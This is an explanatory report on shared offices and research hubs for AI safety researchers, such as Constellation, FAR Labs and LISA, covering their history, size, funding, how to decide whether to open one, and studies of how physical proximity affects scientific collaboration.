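# Shared offices and research hubs for AI safety researchers

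## What these offices are and which ones exist

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the field works in small organizations, and since 2021 several charities have leased or bought buildings where people from many of these organizations work side by side. The best known are in Berkeley, California, and in London. Their operators call them research centres, coworking hubs or coworking spaces, but the name doesn't reliably indicate what happens inside.

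A shared office is a workplace that people from several organizations use daily. One organization, the operator, leases or owns the space, runs it and decides who may use it. A research hub is a shared office where the operator also runs programmes, such as fellowships, talks and support for new organizations. A resident has standing access to the building, while a visitor comes for a day or a few weeks. An anchor organization is a member organization that takes many desks and provides much of the office's steady use. FAR Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, is operated by the research nonprofit FAR AI. It had about 30 members in late 2023, most of them from four anchor organizations.

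Shared offices and research hubs differ in degree, and staffing is a rough guide to the difference. Constellation, the largest of the Berkeley offices, listed 33 staff on its website in 2026, including eight who worked on research programmes and four who worked on the office itself. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) had five full-time staff in early 2025, when it described its co-working space as its primary project. Several training programmes meet at LISA, but outside organizations run most of them, so it is closer to a plain shared office than Constellation is.

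These places look much like the offices of a well-kept technology company. FAR Labs has private offices, dedicated desks, hot desks and a gym. LISA gives residents access to private and open-plan desks at any hour, along with meeting rooms and phone booths. Both serve lunch and dinner, and Constellation employs an executive chef. The operators regard meals as part of how the office works because people from different organizations meet at lunch without arranging it.

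### What sets them apart from other workplaces

People in a shared office may work for different charities, for universities or for nobody, and the operator employs only a small share of them. The operator can withdraw a resident's access but cannot set their research agenda. In a company office, by contrast, one employer pays nearly everyone and decides what they work on.

Besides providing space, a university department appoints its members, usually for years, and it teaches and awards degrees, while a shared office gives researchers access and leaves their appointment to others. Many residents also hold a university post. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, counted remote-working researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and Edinburgh among its users in its first months.

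Operators of AI safety offices select members by field, while commercial coworking companies sell desks to almost anyone who pays. FAR AI requires members to be actively working on AI safety or a related area, which includes advocacy and fundraising. LISA selects for research competence and fit with its mission. It charges long-term residents rates that depend on their circumstances, and Fox and colleagues invited people who could not pay to get in touch anyway.

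Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, a job notice from early 2025, presents the workspace's main selling point as running continuously, unlike a conference venue that is used for a few days at a time. Constellation says this gives relationships, conversations and trust time to develop, but the notice offers no evidence for the claim.

Some places fit more than one of these categories. Lighthaven, in Berkeley, mainly hosts conferences and training programmes, but cohorts that stay for weeks use it much as residents use an office. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, has an office for its own staff that also hosts guests. These differences make costs and attendance hard to compare across the whole group, since one person may use a desk all year while 300 people use a hall for a weekend.

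### Who works in them

Constellation's *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*, a job notice from June 2026, describes daily users from nonprofits, academia, industry and government. Small nonprofits account for much of the regular use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, both worked from LISA in its first months, and ARENA's 2026 list of organizations there still included them. Independent researchers, who typically live on grants and have no employer's office, take individual desks. FAR AI accepts some of them but gives priority to organizations.

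Trainees arrive in cohorts. For example, ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp of four to five weeks, expected around 30 participants at LISA between 5 October and 6 November 2026. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in which teams of three or four write a research paper, plans to use the same building from 11 January to 9 April 2027. Cohorts of this size change how full an office is from month to month, so any headcount should include a date.

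Staff of AI companies and governments more often come alone or for short visits. LISA's early users included at least one remote worker from the AI company Anthropic, and Constellation runs a briefing programme for senior decision-makers from outside the field. Funders also use the offices. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trajan House current goals and updates* lists the grantmakers Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the organizations whose people work at Trajan House, an Oxford office that covers more than AI.

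That mix of tenants reflects the origins of most of these offices in effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the most pressing problems. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (until late 2025), is the movement's largest funder and one of the main funders of AI safety.

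Most of the offices draw on this network for money, staff or both. LISA's first six months of funding came from Open Philanthropy and another grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, according to an early LISA funding proposal. Open Philanthropy's grant page *London Initiative for Safe AI General Support* lists a further £563,600. Constellation's interim chief executive in 2026, Nicole Ross, had previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and at Coefficient Giving. FAR AI, by contrast, covered the day-to-day costs of its office from members' dues in 2023 and sought grants for programmes, visitors and workshops.

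### The main offices in order

Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the web forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. It closed them in March 2023, largely because its leaders had come to doubt the value of growing the community that used them.

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical safety research, was the first operator of Constellation. Constellation Institute now runs it, and Constellation describes the institute as an independent 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Its home page and staff page don't list when the office opened or when it separated from Redwood. When LISA's founders announced their own office, they named Constellation among the existing institutions they wanted to work with, so it was already running by then.

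FAR AI, founded in July 2022, opened FAR Labs in March 2023, the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. It spent about six months on space, food and equipment before inviting open applications. At that point it hoped to add one to three organizations and a handful of independent members.

LISA followed, opening in September 2023. It grew partly out of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Two of LISA's founders, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, were also co-directors of MATS, and a third, Mike Brozowski, had managed MATS's business operations in London. According to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* register entry, the company behind LISA became a registered charity on 14 January 2025.

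Lightcone Infrastructure stopped running a daily office and turned to Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus where it hosts events and programmes, including MATS.

An office can change operators. Constellation passed from Redwood to an independent institute, and Trajan House, which opened in 2021 under the charity Effective Ventures, came under the Centre for Effective Altruism in August 2025. Funders reading about an office's early record should therefore check who ran it at the time.

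### How large they are

The operators count people in different units, so their figures cannot be used to rank them. Even Constellation's own figures are hard to compare. Its early 2025 notice reported over 100 people per week. *Director Site Services*, a Constellation job notice from about March 2026, used nearly identical wording but raised the figure to over 200 per week. Three months later, the facilities notice gave 200 to 400 people per day across five floors.

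The two figures from 2026 are barely compatible. If 400 people use an office on a busy day, at least 400 use it that week, so "over 200" would be a considerable understatement. The weekly figure may cover only regular users, since the March notice separately mentions hundreds of other researchers who make shorter visits each year. The daily figure may include visitors, programme participants and perhaps staff. Constellation has clearly reported growth since early 2025, but it is uncertain how much of the increase between March and June 2026 was growth and how much was a change in what it counted.

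FAR Labs had about 30 members in late 2023 and aimed for 40 to 50. Two years later it had reached the lower end of that range. In *Co-working Space Manager*, a job notice with a deadline of 30 September 2025, FAR AI put the number at over 40 researchers, practitioners and safety advocates.

The most concrete figure for LISA's size is a planned capacity of 120 researchers, budgeted in its early funding proposal when it was preparing to move to a larger office. In early 2025, LISA reported having individual researchers from more than 50 other organizations and universities, but this is a count of affiliations, not of people using the office on a normal day.

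The operators supplied all of these figures, mostly in notices written to attract applicants or money. Two separate organizations, ARENA and LASR Labs, chose LISA's building for their programmes, which is some outside confirmation that it is in use. Their announcements contain nothing about how full it is.

The table compares the main offices. Each entry under "Status" includes the date of the latest notice, booking or report it is based on.

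| Office | City | Operator | Opened | Latest stated size | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Berkeley | Lightcone Infrastructure | August 2021 | None current | Daily shared office | Closed in March 2023 |
| Constellation | Berkeley | Constellation Institute; earlier Redwood Research | No date on its home or staff page | 200–400 people per day (June 2026) | Research hub with fellowships, events and an incubator | Open; recruiting site staff in June 2026 |
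| FAR Labs | Berkeley | FAR AI | March 2023 | Over 40 people (September 2025) | Shared office for organizations and some independent researchers | Open in September 2025 |
| LISA | London | Safe AI London Ltd | September 2023 | Planned capacity of 120 researchers (early funding proposal) | Shared office that also houses training programmes | In use for ARENA's programme in October 2026; LASR Labs due from January to April 2027 |
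| Lighthaven | Berkeley | Lightcone Infrastructure | Successor to the Lightcone Offices | Varies with the event | Venue for conferences and programmes | In use in 2025 |

Some dates in the last column are more recent than others. LISA's status is based on bookings for this autumn and next winter, and Constellation's is based on a notice from the summer. The latest dated evidence for FAR Labs and Lighthaven is from 2025, so anyone who wants to join or fund either should ask the operator about its current status.

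### Smaller and newer spaces

Several other places offer desks to people in the field. In Oxford, Trajan House had room for another three to five organizations in April 2026, according to *Trajan House* (Benter, 2026). In London, GovAI began a trial of co-working space at its King's Cross office, which it had moved into in April 2025, and it expects to run the office as a hub for visitors who work on AI governance (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). In San Francisco, Mox, a coworking space and incubator, announced a guest programme that gives members of partner organizations free access twice a month. The partners include FAR AI, GovAI and Redwood Research, which all have their own offices or close ties to one, so some people are likely to be counted at more than one building.

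## Deciding whether an office is needed

Researchers in a city may lack desks, colleagues, administrative help or jobs, and an office provides only some of these. The founders of the existing offices published their reasons for opening them, and a new operator can check which of those reasons apply in its city.

### The founders' reasons

Fox and colleagues gave the fullest account when they announced LISA in 2024. They described people who finish a training programme such as MATS, or a relevant PhD, then struggle to find a post because the field has few jobs. Some carry on alone. Fox and colleagues wrote that researchers working alone are less productive and lack a community to motivate them and challenge their ideas, though they gave no data for this. They concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have mentors or collaborators, or whose record suggests they would work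 well with new ones, which implies that an office does little for an isolated beginner.

People who want to start an organization have trouble finding co-founders and first employees if they lack a large network, and they lose research time to setting up a legal structure that can receive grants. LISA planned to offer them fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal status of its own.

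Fox and colleagues also argued that ordinary offices suit this work badly. Some research conversations are too sensitive to hold among strangers. A researcher may also need someone nearby who can help install PyTorch, a machine learning library, or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new idea. They wrote that no other office in London at the time hosted only AI safety professionals.

In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR AI listed a professional environment with few distractions ahead of a lively culture and collaboration between members. It called the office an investment in operations and coordination, and planned to train members in building and managing teams. FAR Labs could therefore achieve its main aim of providing good working conditions even if its member organizations never worked together.

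Constellation's case for an office relies more on contact. It argues that trust needs more time than a conference allows, and its job notice *Operations Generalist* presents a permanent site as a quick way to orient newcomers and connect them with the field. Constellation's home page lists four strategies: placing people in jobs, helping founders start organizations, helping existing organizations grow, and convening the field. An operator could pursue the first three from almost any premises, but convening people every day requires a building they want to come to.

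### What has to be true

The case for an office as a place for researchers to meet depends on five claims: the right people will come, they will meet, the meetings will change their work, the changed work will be better, and the gain will exceed the cost. If each claim had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three. FAR AI's argument from working conditions requires fewer assumptions, since members can benefit from a quiet desk without meeting anyone.

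The best evidence that the right people will come is a list of people and organizations that have committed money or days of attendance, followed by attendance records from a trial. Fox and colleagues inferred unmet demand from the calibre of LISA's first residents, who had heard of the office by word of mouth. That shows the office appealed to the people who came, but not how many others would come.

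A student group at Yale had a worse experience with an office it rented for one semester so that members interested in effective altruism could meet without an organizer arranging it. One of the office's managers reported in *Yale EA got an office. How did it go?* that it was used much less than hoped. The office was eight minutes' walk from the centre of campus, in a direction students rarely went. Students can work in libraries and bedrooms, so their low use of the office is weak evidence about professionals who need a desk all day, but an inconvenient location would probably deter professionals too.

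Residents of a shared office may not meet each other if they come on different days or eat every lunch with their own employer's staff. An operator could check by recording which days people attend and asking them, after a few months, whom they first met in the building. The Yale organizers posted a weekly schedule and brought bagels on Sundays because nobody wanted to make the trip and then work alone. Small offices are especially prone to this problem because a few absences can leave one person in the room.

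**The meetings will change their work.** Good evidence for this claim would be a project that someone dropped, a method they adopted or a paper they began because of a conversation in the office, preferably compared with what similar researchers did elsewhere. Friendly conversation alone is not enough. Economists have tested the claim on scientists in other fields.

The Lightcone Offices are the main cautionary case among offices for AI safety. When Lightcone announced the closure, one of the managers wrote that he thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people with a long history together. He also thought people there had done little to invest in one another, though he named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks. These were his impressions, written to explain a decision already made, and he gave no count of projects. But he had helped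 run the office, so his impressions are worth taking seriously for anyone considering opening one.

**The changed work will be better.** People who talk every day can converge on the same mistake. To check for this, an operator needs outside judgements, for example from reviewers who don't know where a project was done. In *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*, Austin Chen listed reasons his own office might fail, including that coworking could harm focus and lead to groupthink. He noted that Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, had refused to offer coworking to its startups. Chen thought it might be good to give organizations many private offices, as Constellation does. LISA's founders instead planned to host a range of research agendas, so that one wrong assumption would not undermine all of them, and expected some to fail.

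An office is worth running only if it does more good than the best other use of the same money and staff time. At Yale, rent was about $2,500 a month, and the two managers together spent about five hours a week on the office. The author was fairly confident that one-on-one conversations and a forecasting group would have done more for members per hour of work, and the group gave up the office. Asking only whether members enjoyed the room could have led to the opposite decision.

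### Other ways to meet the same needs

Most of the needs founders describe can be met without signing a lease. The table lists an alternative for each need and the condition under which an office would do more.

| What researchers lack | Alternative to try | When an office would do more |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable desk | Desks in a commercial office | Residents discuss sensitive work or want neighbours in their field |
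| Time with a particular colleague | A university visit or a travel grant | They need each other every week |
| A first introduction to the field | A workshop every few months | Newcomers need continuing contact before they can contribute |
| Payroll, contracts and legal status | Fiscal sponsorship or another administrative service | The group also needs somewhere to work |
| Quick answers to technical questions | A shared working day each week | The questions come up daily and are too small to schedule |

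Commercial desks are the closest substitute, and operators are unsure how much better their own spaces are. In planning notes from 2026, Mox asked how much value it added over WeWork, a commercial coworking company, or an office that a tenant sets up alone. The answer depends on which other organizations work in the building. Mox acknowledged that, unlike Constellation, it did not have a high density of AI safety organizations, so its tenants get less of the benefit of working near others in the field. Two or three small organizations could also get some of that benefit without an operator by renting adjacent rooms in a commercial building.

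A university visit suits someone who needs a particular supervisor or research group, and it also gives them access to seminars and colleagues from outside AI safety. It rarely helps a whole organization, since a department has little reason to host one. Researchers who want a wider set of contacts can spend time at an existing hub. Constellation offered stays of three to six months in Berkeley, with round-the-clock access and travel reimbursement, according to a 2025 listing titled *Visiting Fellow*. A funder could send several people on such visits and ask afterwards whether their work had changed. If it had not, a similar building at home would be a doubtful investment. Travel grants and visits don't help people whose families or visas keep them where they are.

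Most of the evidence for workshops comes from Kairos, a nonprofit that trains newcomers to AI safety and runs workshops itself. In 2026 it concluded that short, in-person workshops are among the field's most effective ways of developing talent, and the best way it knows to persuade people who have already encountered AI safety to move into it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November, each with about 30 people. But a workshop can prompt a career decision without building the kind of trust that Constellation describes as growing slowly, so this finding is little evidence about established researchers. Kairos itself works mostly remotely and brings its team together three times a year.

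Administrative help is the easiest need to meet without an office. A fiscal sponsor can hold grants and pay staff for projects in several cities. If founders mainly complain about paperwork, an office is an expensive way to help them.

### Choosing the city

Fox and colleagues argued for London on several grounds. They wrote that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had offices. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Researchers and policymakers were within 30 minutes of one another. Immigration rules were easier than in the United States, which mattered to training programmes with international cohorts, and visitors from Europe could reach London easily.

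Their strongest argument concerned people who would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. An office in London can give these people colleagues they could not get from an office in Berkeley. Proximity to companies is a weaker reason, because their employees already have desks and may never visit. Mox is in the same city as several of the leading companies, but wrote in its planning notes that many of their offices were beyond walking distance. It had hoped that their employees would use the space on evenings and weekends, and judged that it was not doing a great job of this. METR, which measures what AI models can do, was meanwhile considering a move to the financial district to be very close to the major companies.

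Berkeley's advantage is that many AI safety organizations are already there. In the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2021 announcement, a team member explained that existing organizations in the Bay Area had made it easier to start an office. He said other cities had a chicken-and-egg problem, because an office needs organizations to fill it and organizations need founders and staff who have a reason to be there. He was answering a reader who argued that Bay Area organizations were competing for the same people while qualified candidates in New York, London and elsewhere had nowhere to apply. The reader had a friend who wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated because any employer would require a move to the Bay Area. The team member agreed that other cities deserved offices, and he hoped to see a hub of about 500 people in the Bay Area and smaller ones elsewhere within five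 to ten years.

The Bay Area's hubs seem to be in Berkeley more because of history than because anyone compared sites. Chen asked leaders at Constellation, Lighthaven, FAR Labs and Open Philanthropy why the hubs were all there when so much important AI work happened in San Francisco. None had a good answer, and all thought that a San Francisco hub made sense. His organization, Manifund, which channels donations to AI safety and other causes, then opened Mox. The funding application, *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025), stressed that Anthropic, OpenAI and the startup industry were based in the city. Mox later attributed its shortage of safety organizations partly to their being in Berkeley. Even within the Bay Area, an operator may therefore have to choose between being near AI companies and being near other safety researchers.

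### A worked example

Suppose a city has 25 AI safety researchers, 15 of whom already work in good offices. All the numbers for this city are invented.

Suppose a city has 25 AI safety researchers, 15 of whom already have good offices. A proposal for 25 desks would overstate the need. Those 15 might move to a new office with better food, but the move would add little to their research and could weaken the places they left. The operator should start by asking the other ten about their plans. If three prefer to work at home, one is about to leave the city, and six expect to come three days a week, the office would have 18 visits over five working days, or fewer than four people on an average day.

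The office would bring together 5% of the city's possible pairs of researchers, since 25 people form 300 pairs and six form 15. If one of the existing offices instead invited everyone on Wednesdays and 18 people came, 153 pairs could meet, although only once a week. The weekly day is better if researchers in the city barely know one another. A rented room would suit the six if they already know whom they want to work with and need daily company.

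Now suppose that a room for six costs $40,000 a year, while a separate office with a manager costs $190,000. The separate office has to produce $150,000 a year in additional value, or $25,000 for each regular user. The operator should be able to explain where that value would come from, and should establish four things before signing a lease:

- what each of the ten researchers lacks at present, asked before anyone shows them a floor plan;
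- whether an anchor organization will commit in writing to a number of desks and a share of the rent;
- how often the 15 researchers with offices would visit, and for what purpose;
- how many people attend during a trial of about three months, judged against a target set beforehand.

In March 2025, Kairos used *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub?* to ask potential users to register their interest before it decided whether to lease a building near Boston. EA NYC and the Centre for Effective Altruism sent out two surveys before they finalized a lease for a general effective altruism office in New York, though the second was mainly about design and layout. People can answer a survey without committing to anything, so a deposit or a promise to come on particular days is better evidence of demand.

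A trial costs more but shows what people actually do. Lightcone opened an office in a WeWork within three weeks to find out whether people wanted one, instead of signing a lease of one to two years. It kept the flexible arrangement for much longer than a trial required, and later estimated that it had paid about one and a half times the necessary rent. An operator should set the trial's end date at the start.

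The operator in the invented city could also fill more desks by admitting a wider range of people. Trajectory Labs, which opened in Toronto in January 2025, gave more than 30 people free access to its office. They included students, volunteers, people changing careers, and full-time practitioners who mostly worked independently or remotely for nonprofits. An office like this can be worthwhile, but much of its purpose is to bring people into the field, so the funder should ask how many of its users later find safety work.

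If the operator admits only established researchers, the invented city does not yet justify a separate office. That could change if an organization with 12 staff and no premises moved there and committed to taking desks. The office would then have 18 regular users, and there would be 72 possible pairs of a newcomer and one of the original six, each pair spanning two organizations.

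## What sharing a building does to collaboration

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, studied engineers in research and development organizations and found that communication between colleagues falls steeply as the distance between them grows, even inside one building (*Managing the Flow of Technology*, 1977). Researchers call this relationship the Allen curve. Friendship follows a similar pattern. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) recounts that Festinger and colleagues reported in 1950 that differences in distance of 22 to 88 feet (7 to 27 metres) did much to determine which residents of a housing development became friends.

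Neither finding shows what a new building would change. Colleagues who want to work together ask for neighbouring desks, and managers seat related teams side by side, so part of the pattern is a selection effect. That effect can be large. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) reports that, on one Paris campus, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than laboratories in different buildings. During a long renovation, when laboratories had little say over where they moved, the difference shrank to 14% and could not be distinguished from chance. Some of the drop may have occurred because many of the new neighbours had only just met. Even so, an operator who credits the building with every joint paper among residents will overstate its effect.

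Proximity could help research in several ways. It can reduce search costs, the time and effort needed to find a suitable collaborator and judge whether to work with them. For example, a resident might meet a future co-author at lunch. Proximity can also produce knowledge spillovers, in which useful knowledge passes from one person or organization to another without anyone paying for it, as when a neighbour warns her that a piece of software is unreliable. Finally, it can produce peer effects, where the quality or presence of colleagues changes how much someone achieves. She might do better work because the people around her are very good. An office could have any one of these effects without the others.

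### Finding new collaborators

The Paris campus was Jussieu, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. Its buildings contained a lot of asbestos, and after France banned the material from public buildings, a separate agency began clearing the campus in 1997. The work took 17 years and required five waves of moves. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice, so many ended up beside neighbours they had not chosen. Catalini matched 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 with the laboratories' locations over time. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 others. He compared each pair's record before and after its move, using the other pairs to account for campus-wide changes.

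Sharing a building made a pair of laboratories 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year. Only 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in any one year, and the estimated gain was about 1.5 percentage points. Collaboration did not rise before the moves, which suggests that laboratories were not arranging to move near partners they already had in mind. It also did not rise in the first two years afterwards.

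Moving apart had no clear effect on whether a pair of laboratories collaborated. Catalini infers that a shared building mainly helps people find each other, because partners who have already met can keep collaborating at a distance. Consistent with this, pairs with little overlap in research topics, who were less likely to meet at the same conferences, gained more from becoming neighbours, while pairs with similar topics showed no significant gain. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

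Distance also affected the quality of joint papers, at least as measured by citations. Among pairs that collaborated, those that had come to share a building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, and pairs that had moved apart produced fewer such papers. Catalini attributes this to frequent meetings, which make it easier to keep improving a good idea.

Researchers have limited time, so a project with a new neighbour may replace a project with someone else. During the moves at Jussieu, the share of laboratories' campus collaborations that involved others in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share involving laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Laboratories also did more of their research internally. Catalini suspects that their new neighbours suited them less well than the ones they would have picked. This comparison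 is weaker evidence than the analysis of pairs, because other things about the laboratories changed during the same years.

The best evidence on search costs comes from a randomized experiment, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady et al., 2017). The researchers worked with Harvard Medical School on a competition for $50,000 grants in medical imaging. Prospective applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012, and 402 people took part. The organizers randomly assigned each person to one of four rooms, where groups of roughly 30 to 40 spent 90 minutes discussing one another's posters. The researchers then compared pairs who had shared a room with pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms.

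About 0.28% of the pairs in the same room later applied for a grant together, against 0.16% of the pairs in different rooms, an increase of 75%. Only 19 pairs from the same room applied together, and at the rate among the other pairs, about 11 would have done so anyway. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, and in the simplest comparison the result is significant only at the 10% level. It is fairly credible that the session helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

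All participants received a booklet with everyone's contact details and posters, so the only advantage for pairs who had shared a room was the chance to talk. This is a reason to doubt that an online directory of AI safety researchers could replace meetings between them.

Pairs who had published together before were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room at the session. This comparison isn't experimental, and people who have published together differ from strangers in many ways, but it fits the Lightcone manager's impression that few new collaborations formed in his office except between people with a long history. There is also no sign that the new teams at Harvard had better ideas. In an initial analysis, reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not.

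The Harvard session mostly helped pairs in the same clinical area, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. At Jussieu, pairs with less in common seemed to gain more. One likely reason is that two neurologists can draft a proposal within weeks of a single conversation, while laboratories from different disciplines may need years of contact to find a shared question.

### Learning from the next room

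Residents can also help one another without starting a joint project. Roche and colleagues looked for this kind of help in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States. Of the settings in this group of studies, it is the closest match to an AI safety hub. Between August 2014 and January 2017, 251 start-ups rented offices in the building, which had five floors, kitchens and a weekly lunch. About 35% of the start-ups there closed or left each year.

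When an office came free, the managers gave it to a company on the waiting list. An earlier version of the study, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, called this assignment random, while the accepted version calls it exogenous, meaning that companies did not choose their neighbours. "Exogenous" is more accurate because the managers prioritised technology companies over service providers and local companies over others. Roche and colleagues found that similar companies did not tend to sit close together, which makes a selection effect less likely.

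To detect knowledge passing between companies, the study tracked the software behind each company's website, such as tools for recording errors or analysing visits. It counted a spillover when a company adopted a technology that another company on its floor already used. Companies within 20 metres' walk of each other, an average of two offices apart, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to do this than companies further apart on the same floor. Companies more than 20 metres apart on the same floor had no more influence on each other than companies on different floors.

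Companies 21 to 30 metres apart also learned from each other if the route between them ran through a common area, such as a kitchen or the space around the lifts. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the earlier version, puts the increase for those pairs at over four percentage points. These distances are useful for planning who sits where. They also imply that an operator can fill a large building with good organizations and still leave most of them too far apart to influence one another.

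Neighbours were most useful for difficult choices. Their effect on adoption was stronger for types of software that had many competing products or were new to the company, and it disappeared where there were few options. Being close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points when companies differed in both industry and kind of customer, but by only 1.4 points when they shared one or the other. Companies in similar businesses may already have had other ways to learn from each other.

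Roche and colleagues also had check-in records for the Friday lunch, which drew about 250 people. Companies with nearby offices were more likely to attend the same lunches and to arrive together. Neighbours that differed from each other seemed somewhat less likely to arrive together, though the evidence is weak. Yet socializing was associated with the largest increase in adoption when companies were both close and different. Without encouragement to mix, people may therefore spend lunch with the neighbours they can learn least from.

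Start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were the most likely to raise money, but only if they attended the lunches. This evidence is much weaker than the results on distance because attendance was voluntary. Founders who enjoy a lunch for 250 people may be better at meeting investors anyway.

### Working beside better colleagues

If good colleagues make the people around them more productive, scientists should publish less when those colleagues suddenly leave. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) tested this using the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. In physics, chemistry and mathematics, between 13% and 18% of the scientists in each field lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. According to *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a forum post about this research, the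 dismissed physicists were 15% of the profession but had received 64% of the citations to papers published before 1933.

Waldinger followed the scientists in these fields at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had lost nobody, and found no evidence that the losses made the first group less productive. He found the same when he looked only at colleagues in the same specialty, such as theoretical physics. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) reports that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the productivity of their local peers.

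Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who had not written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years showed no decline. Many of the co-authors had worked in different departments from the scientists who lost them.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found a similar loss among present-day life scientists after the deaths of prolific researchers. According to Waldinger's description of the 2008 version of their paper, surviving co-authors became 5% to 10% less productive. Alexander Oettl, who later worked on the coworking study, extended this research and found that the loss was also large when co-authors had regarded the dead scientist as very helpful. Azoulay and his colleagues observed only co-authors, not everyone in the same department, so this evidence can't show whether location matters. It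 does support Waldinger's finding that an active partnership can benefit both people considerably.

Other studies of local peer effects have found different results. Waldinger cites Weinberg, who found a mild positive effect among Nobel Prize winners in physics, and Kim, Morse and Zingales, who found positive effects in economics and finance faculties in the 1970s and 1980s and negative ones in the 1990s. He thinks neither study fully accounted for the fact that productive people tend to gather in the same departments.

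The results from Jussieu and Germany are compatible because Catalini measured whether two particular laboratories worked together, while Waldinger measured how much each scientist produced. If a chemist starts a project with a new neighbour and drops one with somebody across town, the first measure rises and the second may not change. The German professors also had partners elsewhere, with whom they corresponded by post. Losing a neighbour did not end those partnerships, just as separated laboratories at Jussieu could keep working together. Matt Clancy similarly writes in *What's New Under the Sun*, a newsletter on innovation research, that being nearby helps people begin and strengthen a relationship but matters less once they have one.

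The dismissals did harm doctoral students in the affected departments, who became less likely to publish their dissertations in top journals and had worse employment prospects, according to Clarivate, a research data company. A plausible reason, given in a separate abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, is that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. A shared office is therefore likely to help newcomers more than senior researchers who already have collaborators. This seems to conflict with the advice of LISA's founders to favour people who already have mentors or collaborators. Both could be right if newcomers benefit only when capable people nearby take time to teach them, as a doctoral supervisor does.

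### A worked example with 250 people

Suppose 250 people share a building and work for 25 organizations of ten people each. They form 31,125 possible pairs (250 × 249 ÷ 2), of which 1,125 are already colleagues and 30,000 span two organizations. Suppose also that, without the building, one in 1,000 of those 30,000 pairs would begin working together each year.

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented but not absurd. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that any two faculty members at Harvard Medical School have a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year. At the invented rate, the 250 people would form 30 new partnerships a year, and a building that doubled the rate would add another 30. Doubling is a larger effect than the 75% increase at Harvard but smaller than the effect Catalini found at Jussieu.

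Thirty extra pairs could mean far fewer than 30 extra projects. A team of four people from four organizations contains six pairs, so five such teams could account for all 30. Some of their projects would replace others that the same people would have done. If three did, the building would have added two projects, plus any benefit to the three replacements from having better-matched members.

Even if the rate doubled, 998 of every 1,000 pairs would not start a collaboration in a given year. Most of them should never meet to explore one, because they share no research question and the meeting would take time from their existing work. Half-hour meetings with all 240 people from other organizations would take each resident 120 hours, or three working weeks. The table compares this approach with a plan in which someone who knows the residents' work introduces 300 promising pairs.

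| | Everyone meets everyone | 300 chosen introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that meet for half an hour | 30,000 | 300 |
| Total time, counting both people | 30,000 hours | 300 hours |
| Assumed share that form a partnership because of the meeting | 0.1% | 5% |
| Extra partnerships | 30 | 15 |
| Time per extra partnership | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |

The assumed 5% may be too optimistic, but even at 0.5%, chosen introductions would still take 200 hours per extra partnership, a fifth of the time that universal meetings require. Chance encounters at lunch take less extra time than scheduled meetings, since people have to eat anyway, and can produce matches that nobody would have predicted. The number of residents who have met is a poor measure of a building's success.

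### How far the results carry over to AI safety

These studies cover French laboratories, American medical researchers, German professors and web start-ups. They measured papers, citations, grant applications and software choices, none of which shows whether research makes AI safer. Two residents could write a widely cited paper together on a question that matters little for safety. The studies are therefore better evidence of whether an office would produce new partnerships than of whether those partnerships would be worth paying for.

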